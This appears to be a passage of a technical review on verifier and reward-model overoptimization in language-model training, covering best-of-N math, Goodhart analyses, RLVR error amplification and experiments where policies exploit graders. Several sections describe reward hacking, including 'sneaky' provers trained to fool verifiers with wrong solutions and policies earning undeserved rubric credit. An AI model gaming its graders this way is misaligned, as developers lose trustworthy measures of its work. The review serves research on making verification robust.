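Accuracy can behave quite differently from these formulas. Suppose that a share p = 0.2 of the generator's solutions to a problem are correct. A small share e are wrong but always get the top score, and the rest are wrong and always rank below the correct ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the samples include at least one correct solution and no top-scoring wrong one. The chance of drawing no top-scoring wrong solution is (1 − e)^N, but this includes the cases in which there is no correct solution either. Subtracting them gives

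accuracy = (1 − e)^N − (1 − e − p)^N.

| N | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 24 | 97.2% (peak) | 99.3% |
| 35 | 96.5% | 99.6% (peak) |
| 105 | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,050 | 35.0% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% |

Making the flaw ten times rarer delays the onset only from 24 samples to 35, but it delays the fall back to 90% accuracy from about 105 samples to 1,050. The safe range, meaning the values of N with at least 90% accuracy, starts at 11 samples in both cases and ends ten times later with the better verifier.

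The decline begins when the benefit of drawing one more sample no longer exceeds the risk. The benefit is the chance that this sample is the first correct one, which shrinks by about 20% with each sample already drawn. After ten more samples it is about a tenth as large, so a tenfold cut in risk delays the start of the decline by only about ten samples. The same cut makes the decline itself ten times slower, because its speed depends on how quickly flawed solutions turn up.

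A later onset can also come with a smaller safe range. If only 2% of the solutions are correct and e is 0.001, accuracy peaks at about 150 samples, six times later than in the original case. But the peak is only 82%, so there is no safe range.

For any positive e, accuracy on this problem eventually falls to zero, but average accuracy on a benchmark may level off above zero. Suppose the generator can produce such flawed solutions for 30% of the problems, and a correct solution always ranks first on the other 70%. Average accuracy then falls toward 70%. Making the flaws ten times rarer only postpones this decline, while removing them completely from half of the affected problems raises the final level to 85%. A larger verifier could therefore change the final level, but only by eliminating the flaws entirely on some problems.

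### What determines where accuracy ends

An imperfect verifier doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so more samples never hurt.

Dorner and colleagues derived an exact formula for how the ranking affects accuracy on one problem. Let F be the false positive rate at some score threshold and T(F) the true positive rate there, so that T traces the ROC curve. The share of all solutions that score below the threshold is

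ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

A wrong solution exactly at the threshold wins if the other N − 1 samples all score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). There are N(1 − p) wrong solutions on average, spread evenly over the values of F from 0 to 1. Adding up their chances of winning gives

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

When N is very large, only values of F near zero contribute to the integral. If the ROC curve leaves the origin with slope s, then T(F) is about s·F there, and ψ(F) is about 1 − F(1 − p + ps). The integral is then close to 1/(N(1 − p + ps)), so accuracy approaches

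1 − (1 − p)/(1 − p + ps) = ps/(ps + 1 − p).

The slope s is how many times more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top of the range. With p = 0.2, the limit is 0% for s = 0, 20% for s = 1 (no better than a single sample), 80% for s = 16 and 90% for s = 36. If some correct solutions outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

The limit also depends on the generator. With s = 16, the limit drops from 80% when the generator's chance of a correct answer, p, is 0.2 to 46% when p is 0.05. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that with imperfect verifiers, no amount of resampling lets a weaker model match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

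For a given generator, a larger verifier changes the limit only if it changes s, and it can become much better on average while s stays the same. For example, suppose a small and a large verifier both give top scores to 4% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, so s = 4. The small one gives middle scores to another 66% of correct solutions and 29% of wrong ones. The large one gives middle scores to another 86% of correct solutions and 9% of wrong ones. All other solutions get low scores, and ties are broken at random. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one, is 0.70 for the small verifier and 0.90 for the large one.

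| N | Small verifier | Large verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 38% | 64% |
| 14 | 39% | 65% (peak) |
| 100 | 47% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The large verifier is never less accurate than the small one, but it is the only one of the two that can be overoptimized. Its middle group is 70% correct and its top group is 50% correct, so a long search replaces picks from the middle group with less accurate ones from the top group. The small verifier's middle group is 36% correct, so its accuracy keeps rising to the same final level. A decline therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is worse, and a developer who chose only by whether accuracy ever fell would pick the wrong one here.

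Conversely, verifiers can perform alike in small searches and differ in larger ones. Dorner and colleagues sampled and scored 1,000 answers to one GSM8K question. Best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with different verifiers up to N=3 and then diverged, as predicted from the slopes of their ROC curves near the origin. Differences in these slopes could also explain why the gap they found between 4B and 32B graders on the whole of GSM8K opened only at larger N.

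A concave ROC curve rules out a decline, but even then we can learn little about s from small searches. Dorner and colleagues proved that in this case too, results up to any fixed N can't rule out a later climb to 100%.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the true score: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. Its theorem that the curve turns at most once under best-of-N is too strong. In the toy case with e = 0.001, if one solution in 100,000 is both correct and scored above everything else, accuracy rises to 97%, falls to about 5% near 4,600 samples, and then climbs toward 100%. The curve can turn as many times as accuracy changes direction along the verifier's score range, so even a long decline doesn't establish where the curve ends.

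### Coarser scores can change the end

The limit also depends on how finely the verifier grades. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that when scores fall into separate levels, best-of-N accuracy converges to the share of correct solutions at the highest level that the generator's solutions reach. In the toy case with e = 0.001, that level contains only wrong solutions, so the limit is zero. Making the flaw ten times rarer would leave the limit at zero. If the verifier instead gave the correct solutions the same top score, with ties broken at random, the limit would be 0.2/0.201, or 99.5%.

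Merging levels doesn't always help, because it also discards real differences between solutions. In the paper's comparison on MATH-500, the solution with the highest combined score from a large set of verifiers was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for solutions accepted by language-model judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring solution was correct only about 43% of the time, while selecting with a single judge call was correct 46% to 49% of the time.

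With a pass/fail verifier and a random choice among accepted solutions, accuracy on a problem rises to a plateau and stays there. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, relate the remaining shortfall to Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Verifiers with the same index can still level off at different accuracies. If 20% of generated solutions are correct, a verifier with true and false positive rates of 90% and 10% levels off at 69% accuracy, while one with rates of 81% and 1% levels off at 95%, though both have an index of 0.8. A larger pass/fail verifier could therefore raise the plateau substantially by accepting fewer wrong solutions, even if it also rejected more correct ones.

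### Does size reduce noise or improve robustness?

Gao and colleagues link *a* to noise and *b* to failures on unfamiliar answers. In their example of such a failure, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

Independent, normally distributed noise slows the gains but never reverses them, so the falls in the experiments must come from a different kind of noise or from something other than noise.

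We can use the best-of-N formula to work out what noise does to a curve that already falls for another reason. Noise makes a search less selective. In a simple model, a search at distance d with a noisy verifier selects as strongly on the underlying score as a noiseless search at distance r·d, where r is the correlation between the noisy and noiseless scores. Replacing d with r·d gives

r·d(a − b·r·d) = d(r·a − r²·b·d).

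Noise therefore multiplies a by r and b by r². This moves the peak from a/(2b) to a/(2rb) but leaves its height at a²/(4b), so making the verifier worse in this way only delays the peak. A larger verifier that was just less noisy would reach the same peak sooner.

The same thing happens in Yano and colleagues' normal model of correctness scores. In the earlier example, the means for correct and wrong solutions were 1 apart, their standard deviations differed by 0.30, and the crossover was at about 260 samples. If those standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score moves the crossover to about 18,000 samples.

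In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell as reward models grew, whereas removing noise in this way would raise it. Larger reward models must therefore have improved in some other way, and the natural explanation is that they handled unfamiliar answers better. In best-of-N, a also changed with size, so noise may also have contributed.

In the reinforcement learning results, one value of a fits every size, which is only weak evidence that size leaves noise unchanged. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero and the formula's value is a, so a shared a means that all the fitted curves cross at one nat of KL divergence, with the larger models ahead after that. The crossing point depends on the fit at small distances, where the formula is least reliable, and on the units, since a would differ between sizes if we measured KL in bits. The result is better evidence that the advantage of size grows as the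 policy moves away from its starting point, as we would expect if larger models were more robust.

Measuring the height of the peak as well as its position would help separate the coefficients a and b. For best-of-N, raising a by 25% and cutting b by 20% both move the peak 25% further out in d. But the rise in a makes the peak 56% higher, while the cut in b makes it only 25% higher. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for correctness verifiers of different sizes.

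### Repeated checks can lower the ceiling

Taking a majority vote over several judgments from a verifier reduces random errors but not consistent ones, which can lower the final accuracy. Suppose that 20% of solutions are correct (p = 0.2) and that a judge accepts each correct solution 95% of the time. The judge also accepts one in ten wrong solutions 60% of the time, because they are plausible, and never accepts the rest. With one call per solution, accuracy levels off at 80%. With a very large number of calls, the majority accepts every correct solution and every plausible wrong one, and accuracy levels off at 71%. Accuracy is lower because voting increases the number of accepted wrong solutions by 67% but the number of accepted correct ones by only 5%.

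*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that repeated calls lower the ceiling on a task exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. The paper tests this with eight language-model judges, sending each call to one of them at random.

| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong solutions | up 5% | down 25% |
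| Acceptance of correct solutions | up 3% | up 7% |
| Effect on the ceiling for individual tasks | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Average ceiling | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

The extra calls also improved measured accuracy on GPQA, by 1.2 points at N=4 and 4.8 points at N=64, but hardly affected it on MATH-500. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

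Repeated calls lowered the ceiling on most MATH-500 tasks. These results don't cover larger verifiers, but they suggest that a larger verifier could also lower the ceiling if it only gives more consistent judgments. To raise the ceiling on those tasks, it would have to reject some of the wrong answers that most judges accept.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even independent noise can cause a decline if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true score plus an error and studies optimization under a KL penalty. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the error is independent of the true score and both are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise the true score without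 limit, provided the true score has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy scores that are no better than the original policy.

Suppose that an error of at least t occurs in one of every t² outputs of the initial policy. A policy that produces errors of about 1,000 in 1% of its outputs gains about 10 points of average proxy score, with a KL divergence of less than 0.1 nats from the initial policy. If it instead produces errors of about a million in one output per 100,000, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The other outputs are no better or worse than before, so a tight limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent the proxy score from rising without a matching improvement in quality.

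Kwa and colleagues also analyzed keeping only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is closer to best-of-N. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the average true score of these outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the average returns to its original value, because the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. The curve then ends where it started, whereas the fitted laws continue below zero.

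Heavy search can leave the true score below its starting level only if errors and quality are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur when the true score is low. Optimization then drives the true score to zero, faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Measuring the tail is therefore not enough to predict where the true score ends up under heavy search.

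The available tests have found little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4B reward model and a 7B one. The 7B model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model but ambiguous on random text, where the 1.4B model's scores were roughly normal. They also searched for text that the 7B model would overrate, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. The chat model was so unlikely to produce this text that using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, and the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

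Many correctness verifiers output a probability between 0 and 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure heavy-tailed errors can cause under a KL penalty. A bounded reward doesn't protect best-of-N, because compressing the scores into a fixed range doesn't change which solution ranks first.

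## Does the advantage of size hold when a model is trained against the verifier?

A verifier that works well for choosing among finished solutions can fail as a training reward. A flaw that affects one solution in a billion hardly matters in a search over 1,000 samples, but training can gradually lead the policy to such solutions, because each update builds on the last. A larger verifier's advantage in selection might not extend to solutions that rare.

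### How training amplifies errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze training against a fixed pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. If a user draws N samples and submits a random accepted one, q is the same for every N. Training can change it. In their analysis, q grows when

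(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in the policy's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct solutions, accepted wrong solutions and rejected solutions, respectively. The first term is positive when changes that favor correct solutions over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong solutions over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so training tends to reinforce accepted wrong solutions more when the policy produces them more often.

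The simplest possible policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of solution, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. For this policy, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so q grows only if more than half of the accepted solutions are wrong. For example, the policy might start with 10% correct solutions, 20% accepted errors and 70% rejected solutions.

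| Share the verifier accepts | Share that is correct |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 10% |
| 52% | 15% |
| 74% | 17% (peak) |
| 93% | 13% |
| 98% | 8% |

Accuracy rises, peaks and then falls toward zero as accepted errors replace correct solutions. If a better verifier accepts a quarter as many wrong solutions, the policy starts with 5% accepted errors. Correct solutions are then the majority of those accepted, and accuracy rises toward 100%. Under selection, accuracy would level off at 33% with the first verifier and 67% with the second. Training can therefore magnify a difference between verifiers, and a larger verifier could change the final accuracy if it removes enough errors. A real network shares its parameters across problems, so an error it learns on one problem can also spread to others.

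Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't show whether the verifier accepted wrong solutions, because the verdicts would look the same if every accepted solution were correct. Any test of how verifier size affects training therefore needs a separate measure of correctness.

In the example, the policy can learn to produce the accepted errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) found that errors without a pattern are much less dangerous. Hou took a program that checks final answers on GSM8K, reversed a random 10% of its verdicts, and used it for both selection and training. Choosing among 32 samples from a 1B model kept only 57% of the gain from a perfect grader. Training the same model kept 91% of the available gain in one run and 106% in another.

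Correct solutions still earned an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training favored correct solutions, and the errors largely averaged out over many solutions. Selection picks only one solution per problem, so errors don't average out. If only 5% of the solutions to a problem are correct, the flawed grader accepts correct solutions amounting to 4.5% of the total and wrong ones amounting to 9.5%, so about two-thirds of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

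With a grader that checked only the format of the answer, training kept 16% to 30% of the gain and selection kept almost none. The policy learned to use the right format 97% of the time. A learned verifier's errors usually have patterns too, so the result with random errors probably understates how much they would harm training. Hou trained for only 80 steps, with a single run for the exact grader.

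### Attacks on verifiers of different sizes

The most direct evidence on size comes from an OpenAI experiment. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family to solve and check grade-school math problems. They kept the prover the same and varied the verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute, from 1/10,000 of the prover's size to the same size.

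In each round of the experiment, a new verifier learned from correct and incorrect solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A new prover then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning in two roles. It received a high reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

To test the verifiers, the team trained separate provers to attack them. Two kinds of attack rewarded convincing wrong solutions but differed in how they penalized correct or unconvincing ones. These attacks succeeded if 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. The third kind rewarded only the verifier's score and succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

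Larger verifiers were harder to exploit. With a verifier 1/100 of the prover's size, no attack succeeded after the first round within 8,000 training steps. With a verifier 1/1,000 of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded until round 4, the last round tested.

Statisticians call a result like "not within 8,000 steps" censored, because it gives only a lower limit on the time to success. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the larger verifier prevents the attack or only delays it. If an attack on the smaller verifier took 4,000 steps, for example, we would know only that the larger one at least doubled the time. The experiment also doesn't measure the onset as defined here, since accuracy must peak well before it falls below 20%.

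Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which the prover had no assigned role and trained only on the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy, which matches the higher peaks that Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models. Among verifiers up to 1/100 of the prover's size, larger ones also needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Verifiers between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the prover's size gained the most from extra rounds.

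The advantage of size did not hold across the whole range. In the game with helpful and sneaky roles, results looked similar for verifiers between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's size. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the provers were accurate but their solutions were again hard to follow. That verifier also did not become more robust in later rounds, though this doesn't mean it was easier to fool than the small ones to begin with.

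The team suggests that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all. When the verifier closely resembles the prover, the prover may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. If that is right, a developer could gain more from a verifier whose weaknesses differ from the prover's than from a larger model of the same kind as the prover.

Kirchner and colleagues also warn that the results at both extremes could come from poor settings. For the game with two roles, they tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only at 1/1,000 of the prover's size, then used it for every other size. The failures at the extremes are therefore less convincing, but the better result at 1/100 is more so, because the tuning favored the smaller verifier. All of these results are for one easy set of problems.

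### Stronger judges in newer training runs

In their earlier rubric experiment, where overoptimization began later with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how the policy exploited each grader. They trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria on which the policy had newly gained credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

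| Domain | Weaker grader, first to last | Stronger grader, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Training against the weaker grader increasingly taught the policy to earn credit it didn't deserve, while the share of undeserved credit from the stronger grader showed no upward trend. On responses written before training, the weaker grader wrongly gave credit two to four times as often as the stronger one. That test understated the difference during training, when the weaker grader gave about seven times as much undeserved credit.

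Both graders made nearly the same mix of mistakes, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement. The stronger grader made mistakes less often but still made every kind, so the model being trained might have found more to exploit in a longer run.

We can't attribute the difference to size, because the two graders differ in many other ways. In tests of other candidates, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 91% of criteria, almost as often as the model with six times as many parameters. A 30B Qwen3 model agreed on only 62% to 68%. A good grader also can't make up for a poor rubric. After training with the stronger grader, judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges that didn't see it preferred the original model.

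In another experiment, a smaller judge did better than a larger one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters to imitate a 120B gold judge, then used them to train policies. A policy trained with a 14B judge that scored responses directly, without reasoning first, earned rising rewards from that judge while its gold score fell. A policy trained with a 4B judge that reasoned before scoring reached a high gold score. After finetuning, direct and reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on ordinary responses, so their agreement there did not predict the difference in the policies' gold scores.

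The 4B judge's success is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the policy earned its high scores with responses that also fooled the gold judge. The team trained the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning, so these judges may have learned the same weaknesses. In Gao and colleagues' experiments too, the plotted curve would keep rising if a policy fooled both the proxy and the gold model.

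*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest recent comparison of verifier sizes in training, though its verifier has an easier job. A policy answers questions about long documents and quotes passages as it reasons. The verifier, an ordinary language model with fixed parameters, scores each quote by how much more predictable it becomes when the verifier is given the question and the document. The policy also receives a larger reward for a correct answer. The table gives scores on LongBench v2, a set of 503 questions about long documents.

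| Policy | No verifier | 1.7B verifier | 4B verifier | 32B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| 8B | 32.8 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 36.8 |

Larger verifiers did better, but the gains shrank quickly with size. Going from 4B to 32B added only 0.6 points for each policy, or about three questions, which could be chance. Yu and colleagues chose the 4B verifier as the best balance of quality and efficiency. The experiment was a weak test of overoptimization because the policy couldn't get the reward for a correct answer by exploiting the verifier, and training lasted only 200 steps. The results do suggest that a small verifier can provide most of the benefit on a narrow scoring task.

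### Do accurate verifiers resist exploitation?

Size might help in training only because larger verifiers tend to be more accurate. Whether accuracy protects against exploitation depends on how we measure accuracy. The access-control experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues test this precisely because they include an exact checker. The table compares the exact checker with the verifier described earlier, which the policy exploited by adding irrelevant reasons, and with verifiers that had other flaws. Every run started at 0.73, and where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

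| Verifier used for training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checker with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model that extracts the cited reasons | 0.87 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.68, 0.65 |
| No penalty for irrelevant reasons | 0.67, 0.64 |

The checker with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones, so it did no clear harm. Random errors did more damage here than in Hou's experiment. Each explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations.

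Before training, the team measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. In the original set of runs, the following formula fit the loss in true score, compared with training on the exact checker:

loss ≈ β × (chance of preferring the worse explanation) × (share of training steps with a learning signal).

The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that gave too much credit on average and 0.77 for those that gave too little. Giving too much credit is worse because it rewards behavior that the policy can learn to repeat. When the team repeated the experiments with different software, these coefficients fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Giving too much credit was still worse, but the formula can't predict the size of the loss in a new setup. Every policy had about 4B parameters, and the experiments didn't vary the verifier's size. But they suggest that a larger verifier would help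 in training if it ranked solutions better, especially if it also stopped overrating wrong ones.

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a less reliable guide to how well a verifier holds up when a model is trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that compare a final answer with a known correct one. Rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form, so the researchers had a language model recheck the rejected answers.

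Finetuning a 1.5B model as a verifier raised its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, from 49% to 62%, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 68% to 73%. But when the finetuned verifier was used to train a 7B policy, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 steps, and accuracy later collapsed. The original 1.5B model, though less accurate, showed no such problem. The policy trained with it reached 57.3% on a set of math benchmarks, compared with 55.6% at best for the policy trained with the finetuned verifier.

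Finetuning doesn't always cause this. Another finetuned 1.5B verifier, more accurate than either of these, led to a better policy than the rule-based program. Either outcome can therefore occur with a more accurate verifier, and one test on ordinary answers couldn't have distinguished them.

Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers on a fixed set of 13 kinds of adversarial wrong answers. The table gives the percentage each verifier accepted, both averaged over all 13 kinds and for the kind it accepted most often.

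| Model family | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, average | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| General-purpose, worst kind | 12.5 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning, average | 12.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | – |
| Reasoning, worst kind | 25.5 | 42.9 | 4.9 | 7.0 | – |
| Math-tuned, average | 23.7 | 22.8 | – | – | 12.0 |
| Math-tuned, worst kind | 77.9 | 61.6 | – | – | 37.8 |

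On average, larger models accepted fewer adversarial answers. But the 72B math-tuned model accepted about twice as many as the 1.5B general-purpose one, so the kind of training can outweigh a 48-fold difference in size. Finetuning the 1.5B reasoning model as a verifier raised the average share of adversarial answers it accepted from 12.3% to 18.8%, even though it became more accurate on ordinary answers.

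The worst kind matters more for training than the average, because a policy needs to find only one weakness to exploit. Among the general-purpose models, the worst rate hardly improved with size. It was 12.5% at 1.5B and 10.0% at 72B, and higher at two of the sizes in between. The larger models still had weaknesses, but they had fewer, so a policy could take longer to find one.

A fixed test like this doesn't fully predict what happens in training either. The original 1.5B reasoning model accepted many of the adversarial answers, but the policy never exploited this weakness during training. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

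The most resistant verifiers were small. A 0.5B model trained to give a verdict without written reasoning accepted 0.1% of the adversarial answers, and a 3B model of the same kind accepted 0.4%. When the team used the 3B model in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every checkpoint they reported, the last at step 550. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, the judges that reasoned first led to higher gold scores. The tasks may explain the difference. Comparing two final answers takes little reasoning, and writing it out gives an adversarial answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. Open-ended responses need more thought to judge, and a model that scores them directly may rely on superficial features that a policy can easily imitate.

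## Does a stronger generator exploit a fixed verifier sooner?

Developers often replace their generators, and a verifier that is reliable with one generator may be exploited by the next. If stronger generators reach the onset of overoptimization sooner, the benefit of a larger verifier would last only until the next generator upgrade.

### Two policies with the same peak

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M reward model, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The true scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize much sooner. The gap between proxy and true score was also almost the same. A 3B reward model gave similar results.

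The 6B policy gained less from optimization because it started with a higher true score. In reinforcement learning, it also covered less KL distance in the same number of steps. If both policies peak at the same KL, the larger one needs more training steps to reach its peak.

Gao and colleagues offer one possible explanation. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works like Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They had first finetuned both policies on human-written answers, so the larger policy may simply model those answers better. It would then start from a better prior without putting more pressure on the reward model.

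The comparison covers only two generator sizes, a factor of five apart, so it could have missed a modest shift. In the earlier illustration, b is 0.30 for a 3M reward model and drops by 0.05 with every tenfold increase in size. With a = 1, best-of-N would peak at about 80 samples with a 12M reward model and about 40 with one five times smaller. If only the ratio of generator size to reward model size mattered, a generator five times larger should shift the peak by the same amount. The true score is nearly flat around its peak, so a shift from 80 to 40 samples would be easy to overlook. The matching gaps between proxy and true score are better evidence, because they don't depend on locating a peak.

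A flat trend between 1.2B and 6B parameters is weak evidence about much more capable generators. The paper's earlier caution about systems that could deliberately manipulate the reward model applies here too.

### Larger policies in newer training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, using policies of 14B and 32B parameters as well as 7B. At the first checkpoint, the panel of stronger models rejected about 39% of the newly gained credit at every policy size. By the end of training, that share rose by about 25 percentage points in all three runs. The policies earned similar scores from the grader, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel.

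The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. The 32B run ended at step 400, so its true peak could be later. With one run per size, the difference between 200 and 250 steps means little, but the largest policy showed no sign of exploiting the grader sooner. If larger policies move less per training step, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, they could still start exploiting the grader at a lower KL, which a comparison by steps could miss.

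In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), hacking became rarer as the policy grew. The team trained vision-language models of 2B to 32B parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards were fixed rules rather than a learned verifier, so only the policy varied in size. A 235B model judged how often the trained policies' responses exploited the reward.

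| Reward rule | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form, plus keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

The first rule strongly favored refusals. Under it, even the 32B policy's responses were worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. Larger policies and a better rule both reduced the problem, but neither removed it. These rates were measured after training, so they don't show when each policy began to get worse.

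The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues heavily rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. As the policy grew from 2B to 8B parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO. However, Canale cites work in which more capable agents reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones. Larger policies may be better at finding shortcuts even if they use them less often.

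Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) came closest to varying the sizes of both the policy and the reward model in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained policies of 9B to 200B parameters with reward models of 32B and 200B. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

The gains also shrank with the 200B reward model, which no policy exceeded in size. At least part of the drop therefore probably has a cause other than policies outgrowing the reward model, such as larger policies having less room to improve. Hou and colleagues measured gains and not peaks, so their experiment can't show which policy overoptimizes first.

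### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

A fixed verifier works better on some generators' solutions than on others. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about a solution and then accepted or rejected it. To compare how well verifiers caught errors, the study used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once.

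On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B, used as a verifier, rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is less than half the verifier's size, so a verifier can be much larger than a generator and still miss most of its errors. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong generators made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

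This sharply reduces the value of verification. Suppose the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and the verifier accepts 90% of the weaker generator's correct solutions and 95% of the stronger one's. With the error rates above, 74% of the weaker generator's accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 24 points, compared with 82% of the stronger one's, a gain of 2 points.

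Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o was the verifier. It helped weak-to-medium generators most, and on one group of fairly easy math problems it narrowed the gap between a 9B and a 27B generator from 10.3 points to 2.5. Using GPT-4o instead of a 7B verifier also helped less when the generator was strong. Upgrading the generator can therefore remove much of a larger verifier's advantage, even if overoptimization starts at the same point.

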